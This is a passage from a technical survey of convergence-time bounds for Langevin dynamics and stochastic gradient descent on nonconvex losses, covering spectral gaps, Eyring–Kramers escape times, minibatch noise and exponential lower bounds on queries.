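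This requirement comes partly from the proof, which adds up the squared size of every gradient error and does not use the tendency of independent errors to cancel over many steps. Naldi and colleagues report that Zou, Xu and Gu used this cancellation in a 2021 analysis, where the batch size does not depend on the gap.

Raginsky and colleagues suggest setting τ = 1/n and letting β grow like log n. The excess loss then falls like 1/log n, which is extremely slow when there are many parameters. For example, a quadratic loss with 1,000 parameters needs β = 50,000 to bring the mean excess loss down to 0.01. If β equals log n, that requires about 10²¹⁷¹⁵ training examples.

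### The worst-case estimate of the gap

To turn the bound into an actual number of steps, one needs a value for λ. Raginsky and colleagues derive a lower bound on λ from their first three assumptions, with a method due to Bakry and co-authors. It uses a Lyapunov function, a function V ≥ 1 that tends to fall along the dynamics whenever the parameters are far from the origin. For any smooth function g, define

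ℒg = Δg − β⟨∇F, ∇g⟩,

which is β times the average rate at which g(W) changes along the Langevin equation. Suppose that ℒV/V is at most −θ outside a ball of radius R around the origin and at most −θ + c inside it. Then

1/λ ≤ (1/θ)(1 + C c R² e^Osc),

where C is a universal constant and Osc is the difference between the largest and smallest values of βF in the ball.

Outside the ball, the fall in V brings the parameters back quickly. Inside, one compares π with the uniform distribution, whose gap on a ball is at least of order 1/R². The density of π varies by a factor of at most e^Osc within the ball, which can reduce the gap by at most the same factor.

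Raginsky and colleagues choose V(w) = exp(mβ‖w‖²/4). Differentiating it gives

ℒV/V = mβd/2 + (mβ)²‖w‖²/4 − (mβ²/2)⟨w, ∇F(w)⟩,

and by dissipativity this is at most

mβ(d + bβ)/2 − (mβ)²‖w‖²/4.

Write K for the first of these two terms, K = mβ(d + bβ)/2. The whole expression is at most K everywhere, and it is −K or less once ‖w‖² reaches

R² = 4(d + bβ)/(mβ) = (4/m)(b + d/β).

So the criterion holds with θ = K and c = 2K. (The paper has these two values the wrong way round, which changes only the factors in front of the exponential.) The result is

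1/λ ≤ 2/(mβ(d + bβ)) + (8C(d + bβ)/(mβ)) e^Osc.

Smoothness limits the oscillation. Since F is never negative and never exceeds M‖w‖²/2 + B‖w‖ + A,

Osc ≤ β(MR²/2 + BR + A) ≤ (2/m)(M + B)(d + bβ) + (A + B)β.

The number of parameters, d, affects this exponent through the size of the ball. Noise acts in all d directions and can carry the parameters to a squared distance of order d/β, so R² has to grow at that rate. The loss can then vary by order d/β within the ball, and multiplying by β gives a term proportional to d. Altogether, 1/λ is at most exp(Õ(β + d)).

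If A, B, b, m and M all equal 1 and β = 2, the exponent is 4(d + 2) + 4 = 4d + 12. The exponential factor is then about 4 × 10²² for 10 parameters and about 10¹⁷⁹ for 100.

At β = 2, however, a Boltzmann sample is not close to the minimum. With M = 10 and the other constants still equal to 1, the d/β law guarantees a mean excess of at most 0.01 only when β is at least 473d. At β = 473d, the exponent 22d + 24β is about 11,400d, and the exponential factor for ten parameters is about 10⁴⁹⁴⁰⁰.

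Weak weight decay also makes the estimate much worse. In the example with L = 1 and γ = 0.01, the theorem requires β to be at least 2/m = 400. With M = B = 1, the exponent exceeds 16 million even at this minimum β, regardless of the number of parameters.

### A bound in one direction

These figures are upper bounds on 1/λ. They guarantee a minimum size for the gap, but do not show that any loss has a gap that small.

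The example in which all constants equal 1 shows how far the bound can exceed the actual value of 1/λ. With M = 1, smoothness makes the function G(w) = ‖w‖²/2 − F(w) convex. With m = b = 1, dissipativity limits the slope of G along any ray from the origin to at most 1/s at distance s. The slope of a convex function never decreases along a ray, so a positive slope would eventually exceed 1/s. The slope of G is therefore never positive. The same holds along the opposite ray, so G is constant on every line through the origin. The only loss that meets the conditions is therefore ‖w‖²/2 plus a constant. Its gap λ equals β = 2 in any number of dimensions, so 1/λ is 1/2, while the bound for 100 parameters contains a factor of 10¹⁷⁹.

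The bound is so loose here because Osc measures the full height of the loss at the edge of the ball, which a run inside the bowl never has to climb to reach the minimum. The true gap depends on the barriers between valleys, and a quadratic bowl has no such barriers.

Raginsky and colleagues call their estimate "very conservative". They write that applying the theorem requires a better bound on 1/λ that uses the structure of the problem and is either polynomial in d or independent of it. For example, they bound 1/λ independently of d for a smoothed version of the loss. But they regard an exponential dependence on β as unavoidable when there are several local minima.

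Some later papers are unclear about whether the estimate bounds the gap from above or below. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Global Convergence of Langevin Dynamics Based Algorithms for Nonconvex Optimization*, write that Raginsky and colleagues proved λ = O(e⁻ᵈ). Taken literally, this means the gap is at most a constant times e⁻ᵈ, but the quadratic bowl is a counterexample. *Global Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (2018) says more carefully that such gaps "can be" exponentially small in d and β.

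### Faster rates, same gap

Much of the later work reduced the number of steps needed to reach a given gap. Xu and colleagues avoided the error that grows with time by studying the discrete updates directly. With full gradients and a small fixed step size, these updates settle into their own distribution, whose average loss differs from that of π by an amount proportional to η/β. The step size therefore no longer has to shrink as the run gets longer. For a fixed β, the number of full-gradient steps needed to bring the average loss within ε of its value under π grows like 1/ε, down from 1/ε⁴. With minibatches, the number of single-example gradients grows like 1/ε⁵, down from 1/ε⁸.

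At ε = 0.01, both changes save a factor of a million. But adding four parameters multiplies the factor e^(4d+12) from the earlier example by about nine million. Xu and colleagues keep a factor of exp(Õ(d)) in all their counts. Their convergence rate is proportional to ρᵈ, where ρ is an unspecified constant between 0 and 1. For 100 parameters, ρᵈ is about 3 × 10⁻⁵ if ρ = 0.9 and about 8 × 10⁻³¹ if ρ = 0.5. Their minibatch size must still grow as the inverse fourth power of this rate.

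Naldi and colleagues reduced the power of the gap-related factor itself. They start from a result of Vempala and Wibisono for full gradients, in which the relative entropy to π after k steps is at most

exp(−αkη/β) D₀ + 8dηβM²/α,

where D₀ is its initial value. The second term, which comes from the finite step size, does not grow with k. The 2017 proof turns relative entropy into Wasserstein distance before bounding the loss, and this detour costs a factor of 1/√α. Naldi and colleagues skip it with an inequality that bounds the difference in average loss directly, by a constant times √D + D/2.

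The table compares the counts, omitting constants and logarithms. In it, C = 1/α and λ̂ is the convergence rate of the discrete updates. The entries for Raginsky and colleagues are Naldi and colleagues' translation of the 2017 result.

| Analysis | Steps with full gradients | Single-example gradients with minibatches |
|---|---|---|
| Raginsky and colleagues | β⁷C⁵/ε⁴ | β¹³C⁹/ε⁸ |
| Xu and colleagues | d/(λ̂ε) | d⁷/(λ̂⁵ε⁵) |
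| Naldi and colleagues | β²dC²/ε² | β⁴dC³/ε⁴ |

The step count that Xu and colleagues give for the full-gradient method looks the best, since it contains only the first power of 1/λ̂. Naldi and colleagues object that its constants may contain further exponential factors, because they come from estimates whose dependence on β and d nobody has worked out. They also consider e^(−Õ(d)) too coarse to describe a gap, because λ and λ³ both fit it.

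The lower power matters most when C is moderate. For C = 10⁶, the factor C⁵ is 10³⁰, far beyond what any computer can do, while C² is 10¹², which may be feasible for a small model. For C = 10²⁰, even C² is out of reach, at 10⁴⁰.

β matters too, because C can grow exponentially with it. Naldi and colleagues report that a 2022 analysis by Kinoshita and Suzuki has a step count of β²dC³/ε, which has a better dependence on ε than Naldi and colleagues' own count. But the 2022 proof doubles the part of the bound from the Boltzmann sample's own excess, so β has to be about twice as large for the same guarantee. If C grows like exp(sβ) for some constant s, doubling β squares C.

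Several papers added momentum, so that the gradient and the noise act on a velocity, which moves the parameters. For a certain class of losses, *Global Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* finds that this improves the dependence on the gap. Chau and Rásonyi then proved a bound on the tracking error that does not grow with the number of steps. They compare the algorithm with the continuous equation over blocks of about one unit of time, and errors from earlier blocks fade as the equation converges. If they fade slowly, errors from many blocks are present at once, so the constant in the bound should still grow as the convergence rate falls. The rate they use contains a factor exp(−Λ), where Λ is proportional to d plus a multiple of β.

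Lytras, Makras and Sabanis (2026), in *The Tamed Subgradient Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm beyond Convexity*, obtain a convergence rate that does not depend on d, but they assume more than dissipativity. For any two points x and y at least a distance R apart, their condition is

⟨∇F(x) − ∇F(y), x − y⟩ ≥ μ‖x − y‖²

for some μ > 0, so the loss has to curve upwards at long range. The rate is independent of d only if R, μ and the other constants are too, and in general it still falls exponentially with β. Since an excess loss of ε requires β to be of order d/ε, the number of parameters comes back into the exponent through β.

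In their main experiment, Lytras and colleagues trained small language models with a variant of their algorithm. They put the relevant β at about 10¹² and left out the injected noise, because at that temperature it would be far weaker than the minibatch noise.

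## How barriers set the spectral gap

At low temperature, the spectral gap λ depends mainly on a single barrier. If a run has to raise the loss by Δ to leave a valley, it stays there for a time of order exp(βΔ), and 1/λ grows with β at the same exponential rate. The exponent βΔ can be much smaller than the exponent in the 2017 worst-case estimate.

### The time to leave a valley

Take a loss in one dimension with a valley whose lowest point is u, a ridge whose top is s, and another valley at v on the far side. Start many runs of the Langevin equation at u and, whenever one reaches v, move it back to u. The population soon settles into a steady state in which a constant current J of runs crosses the ridge. Adding the current due to the gradient and the current due to the noise gives

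J = −F′p − (1/β)p′ = −(1/β) e^(−βF) (p e^(βF))′.

Now multiply by βe^(βF) and integrate from u to v, where p is zero. The result is

βJ ∫ e^(βF) dw = p(u) e^(βF(u)).

Inside the valley the density is nearly proportional to exp(−βF), so the number of runs there is p(u)e^(βF(u)) times the integral of exp(−βF) over the valley. Dividing this number by the current gives the mean time T that a run spends in the valley:

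T ≈ β · ∫ e^(βF) dw (over the ridge) · ∫ e^(−βF) dw (over the valley).

For large β, only the top of the ridge and the bottom of the valley contribute much. Replacing F by a parabola at each of them gives

T ≈ 2π / √(F″(u)|F″(s)|) · exp(βΔ), with Δ = F(s) − F(u).

In d dimensions, the lowest point on the ridge is a saddle, where the loss curves downwards in one direction and upwards in the other d − 1. The same reasoning leads to the Eyring–Kramers law, which chemists and physicists first used for the rates of chemical reactions:

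T ≈ (2π/μ) · √(|det H(s)| / det H(u)) · exp(βΔ).

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of F, and μ is the size of its one negative eigenvalue at the saddle. Each determinant is the product of the curvatures at the point where it is evaluated.

*Metastability in reversible diffusion processes I* (Bovier, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2004) gave the first rigorous proof in more than one dimension and showed that the relative error is at most of order (log β)/√β. Some older sources have π in place of 2π because they count a run as an escape once it reaches the saddle, though about half of these runs fall back.

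### A double well

The loss F(w) = (w² − 1)² has minima at −1 and 1, where its curvature is 8, and a ridge of height 1 at zero, where its curvature is −4. The factor in front of the exponential is 2π/√32, so

T ≈ 1.11 · exp(β).

T is about 165 at β = 5, 24,500 at β = 10 and 5.4 × 10⁸ at β = 20. Including the next term in the expansion multiplies T by 1 + 3/(8β), which adds about 4 per cent at β = 10. With a step size of 0.001, SGLD takes about 24 million steps to cross once at β = 10 and 540 billion at β = 20.

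Runs cross the ridge in both directions, so any imbalance between the two valleys decays at a rate of 2/T. This rate equals λ/β, so λ = 2β/T, or about 0.0008 at β = 10 and 7 × 10⁻⁸ at β = 20. Since both valleys are equally deep, the small gap slows how quickly the runs even out between them but does not delay finding a global minimum. If one valley were higher, a run starting there would have to wait for a crossing to reach the global minimum, and λ would be close to β/T, where T is the time to leave the higher valley.

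The time a run takes to leave a valley varies widely. Bovier, Gayrard and Klein (2005), in *Metastability in reversible diffusion processes II*, prove that these times approximately follow an exponential distribution, so about 1 per cent of runs leave within the first hundredth of the mean time T. If we start 1,000 independent runs in the same valley, the first leaves after about T/1,000 on average. In the double well, however, raising β by 7 lengthens the mean time enough to cancel this speed-up.

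### Which barrier counts

With more than two valleys, each local minimum has its own barrier, which is the climb from that minimum to the highest point on the easiest route to the global minimum. The largest of these barriers, Δ, sets the spectral gap. Suppose there are three valleys in a row. The first contains the global minimum, where the loss is 0. The lowest loss is 0.3 in the next valley, A, and 0.2 in the last, B. The pass between the first valley and A is at 0.5, and the pass between A and B is at 0.6. A run at the bottom of A has to climb 0.2 to reach the global minimum, while a run at the bottom of B has to climb 0.4 to get over the pass at 0.6. Therefore Δ = 0.4, and the gap shrinks like exp(−0.4β) even if every run starts in A.

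In their 2005 paper, Bovier and colleagues also describe the other slow rates. The dynamics has one exponentially small decay rate for each local minimum other than the global one, and each rate is the inverse of the mean time to move from that minimum to a deeper valley. In the example, the two rates are of order exp(−0.4β) and exp(−0.2β), and neither depends on the climb of 0.5 out of the global minimum. *Exit event from a metastable state and Eyring-Kramers law* (2018) points out that these results give no information about how long a run takes to leave the global minimum for another valley.

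The theorem assumes that F is three times continuously differentiable and has finitely many local minima, and that its gradient grows without limit far from the origin. The Hessian of F must have no zero eigenvalues at the minima and the relevant saddles. Each relevant route must have only one lowest saddle, and every valley must have a different depth, measured as the climb needed to leave it.

Menz and Schlichting (2014), in *Poincaré and Logarithmic Sobolev Inequalities by Decomposition of the Energy Landscape*, derive the law for the gap in another way, which also shows why a barrier makes the gap small. They divide the space into one region for each valley. If Pᵢ is the mass of π in region i, and Eᵢ and Varᵢ are the mean and variance within it, then

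Var(g) = Σ Pᵢ Varᵢ(g) + Σ PᵢPⱼ (Eᵢg − Eⱼg)²,

where the second sum runs over pairs of regions. Within a region, the Poincaré inequality holds with a 1/λ of order 1/β, so runs spread out quickly there. The differences between regions account for the exponential, because a function that changes only on the ridge has a tiny mean squared gradient.

Their method also applies to the log-Sobolev constant α. When a single minimum is lowest and the minimum that sets the gap is higher by h, α is smaller than λ by a factor of at most about βh/2 for large β. At β = 100 and h = 0.1, this factor is 5. When the two lowest minima have the same loss and the same product of curvatures, α and λ are nearly equal. Using the stronger log-Sobolev inequality therefore does not change the exponent.

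### How the number of parameters enters the prefactor

The square root in the Eyring–Kramers law measures how much narrower the pass is than the valley. If the loss curves r times as strongly at the saddle as at the minimum in each of the d − 1 directions across the route, and equally strongly along it, the square root is r^((d−1)/2). For r = 4 and d = 101, this equals 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. At β = 100, a barrier of 0.1 contributes a factor of only e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The narrowness of the pass therefore lengthens the wait far more than the height of the barrier does, and has the same effect as raising the barrier from 0.1 to 0.79.

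Blassel, Lelièvre and Stoltz (2025), in *Quantitative low-temperature spectral asymptotics for reversible diffusions in temperature-dependent domains*, call a narrow corridor of this type an entropic obstacle. It can trap a run even where the route hardly rises, because many coordinates must move together in the right way to get through.

As with narrow and wide minima, only the directions in which the curvatures differ matter. Several passes shorten the wait because their escape rates add up. Ten passes of equal height and shape divide T by ten, and if the number of passes grows exponentially with d, it could offset the narrowness of each pass.

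Flat directions in the valley have the opposite effect. At a degenerate minimum with learning coefficient ℓ, the integral of exp(−βF) over the valley shrinks like β^(−ℓ), apart from logarithms, whereas at an ordinary minimum it shrinks like β^(−d/2). If the saddle is not degenerate, the escape time is therefore longer by a factor of order β^(d/2−ℓ). For d = 20, ℓ = 5 and β = 100, this factor is 10¹⁰. The theorems of Bovier and his co-authors exclude degenerate minima, but *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells* (2026) addresses them.

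### Limits at a fixed number of parameters

All these theorems describe what happens as β grows while the loss, and with it d, stays fixed. *Mechanisms for Quantum Advantage in Global Optimization of Nonconvex Functions* (Herman, Ozgul and colleagues, 2025) quotes a version in which the law for the gap holds once β exceeds a threshold that depends on the loss. The theorem does not give this threshold, which may grow with d, so the law may be inaccurate for a model with millions of parameters even when β is large.

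Small errors in each direction can also multiply. The law approximates the loss with a parabola in every direction, which causes a relative error of order 1/β in the double well. If each of d directions contributed a factor of 1 + 0.2/β and nothing cancelled, the total error would be a factor of about exp(0.2d/β). For d = 10,000 and β = 100, this is about 5 × 10⁸. At β = 50d it is 1.004, but terms that couple pairs of directions could add more, since there are about d²/2 such pairs.

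However, a large number of parameters does not by itself make the gap small. A loss that sums d copies of the double well, one for each parameter, has 2ᵈ minima, but the coordinates move independently, so at any fixed β the gap is the same as for one coordinate. Mathematicians have also extended the Eyring–Kramers law to random fields, which have infinitely many dimensions, and *Metastable transition times of the 1D dynamical sine-Gordon model* (2025) studies one such field. In such models, the curvatures at the saddle and the minimum can agree so closely in all but a few directions that the ratio of determinants stays finite.

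### Escape with minibatch noise

SGD without injected noise does not settle into exp(−βF), so the spectral gap of Langevin dynamics doesn't apply to it directly. Barriers still delay it exponentially. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes*, study the expected number of steps until SGD with a fixed step size η comes within a small distance of a global minimum. It is of order

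exp(E/η),

where E depends on the loss, the gradient noise and the starting point. More precisely, for any c > 0 the expected number lies between exp((E − c)/η) and exp((E + c)/η) once η is small enough. The lower bound also requires the loss to rise steeply enough in a wide enough region around the global minimum. Even a small c leaves the prefactor very uncertain. At η = 0.01, c = 0.05 allows an error of a factor of 148 in either direction.

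To climb a barrier, SGD needs a long series of gradient errors that happen to point uphill. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in each coordinate, the probability of following a path with velocity v is of order exp(−cost/η), where

cost = ∫ ‖v + ∇F‖² / (2σ²) dt.

A path's action, which measures how improbable the path is, is zero when it follows the gradient downhill, since then v = −∇F. The uphill path with the least action retraces the downhill path in reverse, with v = ∇F. Its action is 2/σ² times the rise in loss, so for a single barrier E = 2Δ/σ². This agrees with the Langevin result, because SGD with such noise is SGLD with β = 2/(ησ²). The variance σ² is inversely proportional to the batch size, so doubling the batch or halving the step size squares exp(E/η). *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) also notes that larger batches and smaller steps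 make barriers harder to cross.

For a landscape with many valleys, Azizian and colleagues draw a transition graph whose nodes are the minima, saddles and other critical points. Each edge has a weight that measures the difficulty of the easiest direct move between its two nodes. They choose one outgoing edge for every node except the global minimum, so that all routes end at the global minimum and the total weight is as low as possible. They then repeat the calculation with one edge fewer, so that the starting point has no route to the global minimum. E is the difference between the two totals.

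In the example with three valleys in a row, a run that starts in A has to climb only 0.2, yet the graph gives E = 2 · 0.3/σ² because some runs first go the wrong way. With ησ² = 0.04 (β = 50) and ignoring prefactors, most runs leave A over the lower pass after about e¹⁰ steps, or 22,000. But a fraction e⁻⁵, or 0.7 per cent, crosses into B and stays there for about e²⁰ steps, or 490 million. These few runs raise the average to about 3.3 million steps, roughly 150 times that of a typical run. The mixing time is even longer, about 490 million steps, because the gap also covers populations that start in B.

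Azizian and colleagues tested their formula on a modified three-hump camel function, a standard test function with two parameters. Their version has three minima in a row. They started SGD near the middle minimum, with the global minimum on one side and a trap deeper than the starting point on the other. For each step size η, they made 500 runs with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 50. A straight-line fit of the log of the number of steps against 1/η had an R² of 0.99. When they fixed the slope at its theoretical value and fitted only the intercept, R² was 0.97. The run times formed two clusters, which roughly matched the direct route and the detour through the trap.

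The experiment supports the predicted exponent but doesn't test any prediction of the prefactor. It also used noise of equal strength in every direction, which makes the algorithm equivalent to SGLD, so it provides no evidence about real minibatch noise. Strictly, the theorem does not cover Gaussian noise, because it assumes that the noise at w never exceeds a fixed multiple of 1 + ‖w‖. *Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization* (2026) fills part of this gap by proving directly that SGD with Gaussian noise and a fixed step size η needs an expected time at least exponential in 1/η when the objective is a sum of identical one-dimensional losses and SGD starts in the wrong valley of each.

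### Shallow minima in neural networks

E is small if every valley without a global minimum is shallow. Azizian and colleagues bound E by the depth of the deepest valley that SGD may have to pass through on its way to the global minimum, with a correction that vanishes for nearly Gaussian noise. They also show that E is zero for every starting point if and only if every local minimum is global. In that case, the expected time to reach the global minimum grows more slowly than any exponential in 1/η.

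They combine these results with earlier work on neural network losses. Under certain conditions, a network with a hidden layer at least as wide as the number n of training examples has no local minima other than global ones. Narrower networks generally have non-global minima, but hidden layers of width about √n can make these arbitrarily shallow. How shallow they must be for SGD to escape quickly depends on the noise. With η = 0.01 and σ² = 1, a valley of depth 0.01 slows SGD by a factor of about e², or 7, and a valley of depth 0.1 by about 5 × 10⁸.

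However, the theorem assumes some noise in every direction at every point. Minibatch noise is a combination of n vectors, each the gradient for one example minus the average gradient, so it can point in at most n − 1 independent directions. A network with more parameters than examples therefore has directions with zero noise. If the network can fit every example perfectly, the noise also vanishes at the global minimum. Azizian and colleagues leave this case to future work.

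### Noise that depends on the landscape

Minibatch noise is often stronger where the loss has higher curvature. As a rough model, suppose its variance is constant along the escape route and equal to κa, where a is the curvature at the minimum. The escape time is then of order exp(2Δ/(ηκa)). For Δ = 0.1 and ηκ = 0.01, SGD takes about 5 × 10⁸ steps to leave a valley with a = 1, but only about 150 to leave one with a = 4. If the noise were equally strong everywhere, SGD would leave the second valley only twice as fast as the first.

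*Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) analyses a two-valley model in which the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian. SGD spends a larger share of its time in the flatter valley than the Boltzmann distribution predicts. This helps global optimisation only if the flatter valley is also the lower one. The proportionality is an approximation, since *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) argues that the noise grows faster than the curvature.

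Noise that is strongest in the steep directions can also fail to help a model escape when the way out is flat. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) examines a training plateau where the loss was about 500 times shallower along the way out than along the steepest direction. It argues that stronger minibatch noise tends to keep a model on such a plateau, because the noise mostly pushes the parameters in directions that do not lead out.

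With a squared-error loss, the noise depends on the loss as well. The gradient for each example is proportional to the error on that example, so the noise variance is roughly proportional to the loss. If σ² = κF, a formula in the appendix of Azizian and colleagues' paper replaces the rise in loss by a logarithm, and the escape time becomes of order

(F(s)/F(u))^(2/(ηκ)).

The escape time then depends on the ratio of the two losses. For ηκ = 0.1, climbing from a loss of 0.2 to 0.4 takes about a million steps, but climbing from 2.0 to 2.2 takes only about 7, although both barriers are 0.2 high. As F(u) approaches zero, the escape time goes to infinity, so SGD cannot leave a perfect fit.

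A large step size can also carry the parameters out of a sharp valley without any noise. The formula exp(E/η) and theories of the small-η limit leave out this effect. In a one-parameter example in *Stochastic learning flow* (2026), gradient descent with a small step size ended in a sharp local minimum, while a larger step size moved it to a broader valley containing the global minimum.

The other effect arises if the gradient noise has heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are not extremely rare. A few large jumps can then carry the parameters over a ridge regardless of its height. *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape* (2025) analyses SGD with such noise and with each step clipped to a maximum size. The escape time grows only as a power of 1/η, with an exponent that depends on the valley's width relative to that maximum. For small η, this form of SGD spends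 almost all its time in the widest valleys, which need not be the lowest.

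## Why the number of steps can grow exponentially with the number of parameters

Bringing the mean excess loss of a Boltzmann sample down to ε requires β to be about d/(2ε), and leaving a valley behind a barrier Δ takes a time of order exp(βΔ). Together, these two results give a time of order

exp( (d/2)(Δ/ε) ).

With Δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the exponent is 5d, so each additional parameter multiplies the time by e⁵, or about 148. For ten parameters, the factor is e⁵⁰, about 5 × 10²¹. This is far smaller than the factor of 10⁴⁹⁴⁰⁰ from the 2017 estimate for ten parameters at the same accuracy, but it still grows exponentially with d. If the minimum is degenerate with learning coefficient ℓ, ℓ replaces d/2 and the exponent is ℓΔ/ε.

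The formula treats d, Δ and ε as independent, although the barriers of a loss often change as the model grows.

### A hundred double wells

In a simple example, a function V of one parameter has two valleys. The floor of the higher valley is 1 above the floor of the lower one, and the ridge between them is 1 above the higher floor, so Δ = 1. Each of 100 parameters has its own copy of V and starts in the higher valley.

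Suppose first that the loss is the sum of the 100 copies. At a fixed β, the spectral gap is the same as for one parameter. But for the total excess to be 0.1, the excess per parameter must be only 0.001, which requires β = 100/(2 · 0.1) = 500. Crossing the ridge then takes a time of order e⁵⁰⁰, or 10²¹⁷.

If the loss is the average of the copies, an excess of 0.1 again requires β = 500, but a single parameter now has to raise the loss by only 0.01 to cross its ridge. The exponent is therefore 5. Each parameter follows

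dwᵢ = −(1/d)V′(wᵢ) dt + √(2/β) dBᵢ,

which is the Langevin equation for V at inverse temperature β/d = 5, slowed down by a factor of d. The crossing time is of order 100 · e⁵, or about 15,000.

| Loss | Excess ε | β | Barrier | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.1 | 500 | 1 | 500 |
| Average | 0.1 | 500 | 0.01 | 5 |
| Average | 0.001 | 50,000 | 0.01 | 500 |

The first and third rows describe the same task, because dividing the loss by 100 also divides the excess by 100. The time grows exponentially with the number of parameters when the barriers are large compared with ε/d, the excess per parameter.

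The training loss of a network is an average over its n training examples, not over its d parameters. If leaving a valley requires raising the error on one example by 1 while the others stay the same, the barrier is 1/n and the exponent is d/(2εn). For ε = 0.1, the exponent is 5 if the network has as many parameters as examples and 500 if it has 100 times as many. If leaving the valley instead requires raising the error by 1 on a fixed share of the examples, the barrier does not shrink as n grows, and the exponent is proportional to d.

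Even for the sum, the exponent of 500 comes from using a single temperature. At β = 5, the parameters settle within a time of a few hundred. If the valleys have the same curvature, each parameter is then in its lower valley with a probability of about 99.3 per cent, and all 100 are there in about half of the runs. Turning off the noise then brings those runs to the global minimum. Starting hot and cooling later works here because the parameters do not interact and each is usually in its lower valley even at the high temperature.

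### A minimum hidden in one of many balls

Ma and colleagues proved in 2019 that for other losses, no temperature schedule helps, and neither does any other method that examines the loss point by point. They count the queries an algorithm makes. Each query returns the value of the loss and its derivatives of any order at a point the algorithm chooses. The algorithm may use all earlier results to choose the next point, and it may make random choices.

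They consider M-smooth losses that are strongly convex outside a ball of radius R. For such losses, Ma and colleagues show that reaching an excess below ε with a fixed probability can take at least

Ω( (MR²/ε)^(d/2) )

queries, where Ω means "at least of this order". Their proof hides the global minimum in one of many small balls. Let r = √((2π² + π)ε/M), which is about 4.8√(ε/M). Within a distance of R/2 from the origin, the loss is zero except in one ball of radius r with centre c, where it is

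F(w) = (ε/2)[ cos( π(‖w − c‖²/r² − 1) ) − 1 ].

Inside the small ball, the loss is −ε at the centre and rises to zero at the edge, where it joins the flat part with zero slope. The ball's radius r is just large enough to keep the curvature within M. Further than R/2 from the origin, the loss rises as μ(‖w‖ − R/2)² for some μ > 0. Only points inside the ball have an excess below ε.

To count the possible positions of this ball, pack balls of radius r into the flat region, without overlaps, until no more fit. Every point within R/2 − r of the origin must then lie within 2r of one of the centres, since otherwise there would be room for another ball. So if there are K balls, doubling their radii makes them cover a ball of radius R/2 − r. Comparing volumes gives

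K ≥ ( (R/2 − r)/(2r) )ᵈ.

The dip is equally likely to be in any of the K balls if its position is chosen uniformly at random. A query outside the ball with the dip gives the same answer wherever the dip is, so each query rules out at most one ball. After T queries, the probability of having found the dip is at most T/K, so an algorithm needs at least pK queries to succeed with probability p. This bound holds on average over the K positions, so every algorithm needs at least pK queries for at least one position to succeed there with probability p.

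For M = 1, R = 10 and ε = 0.01, the radius r is 0.48 and K is at least 4.7ᵈ. This lower bound is about 5.6 million for ten parameters and 10⁶⁷ for 100. The result does not depend on any unproved conjecture such as P ≠ NP.

The loss in this proof has no barriers. A straight line leads from any point in the flat region to the dip without going uphill, so the formula exp(dΔ/(2ε)) gives no delay. Langevin dynamics is slow here because it wanders at random through a region where the ball it must find fills a tiny share of the volume. The mean time to find the ball is of order (R/(2r))ᵈ, apart from factors that grow more slowly. For 100 parameters in the example, this is roughly 10¹⁰².

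Ma and colleagues conclude from the query bound that the Langevin algorithm cannot optimise such losses in a number of steps polynomial in d. Their step count for Langevin dynamics, exp(Õ(dMR²/ε)), is only an upper bound, and in this example it is far too high. Its exponent is of order a million for 100 parameters, whereas a time of 10¹⁰² corresponds to an exponent of about 235.

### Sampling at a fixed temperature

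The title of their paper, *Sampling Can Be Faster Than Optimization*, refers to a second theorem about the same class of losses. If β is fixed at 1, the Langevin algorithm comes within a fixed distance of the Boltzmann distribution after a number of steps of order

e^(32MR²) (M/μ)² d log d,

where μ is now the smallest curvature outside the ball. The count is almost linear in d, but exponential in MR².

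The proof replaces the loss with a convex function that agrees with it far from the origin. The difference between the two functions varies by at most 16MR², so the log-Sobolev constant α for the loss is smaller than the one for the convex function by a factor of at most e^(16MR²). The step count grows like 1/α², which doubles the exponent to 32MR². Even for MR² = 1, the resulting factor is about 8 × 10¹³. At inverse temperature β, βM replaces M, and because optimisation needs a β that grows with the number of parameters d, the exponent then grows with d too.

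Sampling can be this easy because typical samples lie far from the region where the loss is non-convex. For the quadratic loss ‖w‖²/2 at β = 1 with 1,000 parameters, samples lie about 32 from the origin, and the ball of radius 1 around the origin holds only about 10⁻¹²⁸⁵ of the probability. Changing the loss inside that ball by a few units hardly affects the distribution, but it can move the global minimum anywhere within the ball.

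In an experiment with Gaussian mixtures, Ma and colleagues compared the Langevin algorithm with expectation–maximisation (EM), which alternates between assigning data points to clusters and updating the cluster centres. The number of gradient queries EM needed from random starts grew exponentially with the dimension of the data, and was too large to measure from dimension 10 onwards. The Langevin algorithm converged within 1,500 queries in dimension 32. However, EM had to find the single best set of centres, while the Langevin algorithm only had to produce accurate averages over its samples.

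### Lower bounds for sampling

Sampling becomes exponentially hard too when the class of distributions is broader. He and Zhang (2025), in *On the query complexity of sampling from non-log-concave distributions*, show that in the worst case every sampler needs

(LM/(dε))^Ω(d)

queries, and that a Langevin-based method needs no more than this, apart from the constant in the exponent. The symbols in this formula are theirs. L is the smoothness constant of minus the log-density, which for the Boltzmann distribution is β times the smoothness constant of the loss. M bounds the mean of ‖w‖², and ε is the permitted sampling error in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event.

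At the β needed for optimisation, L is proportional to d, so d cancels in the base. For example, if the loss has smoothness constant 1, the mean of ‖w‖² is 100, the target excess loss is 0.01 and the sampling error is 0.03, then L = 50d and the base is about 170,000 for any number of parameters.

The proof by He and Zhang also hides a ball, but the ball must hold a share of the probability comparable to the permitted error. Otherwise a sampler could miss it and still be accurate enough. They start with a Gaussian and raise its density to a constant level in a ring far from the origin. On this plateau, a small bump can give a ball the required probability. In the thin tail of an ordinary Gaussian, the bump would have to be much higher, and therefore wider to stay smooth, which would leave fewer separate places to hide the ball.

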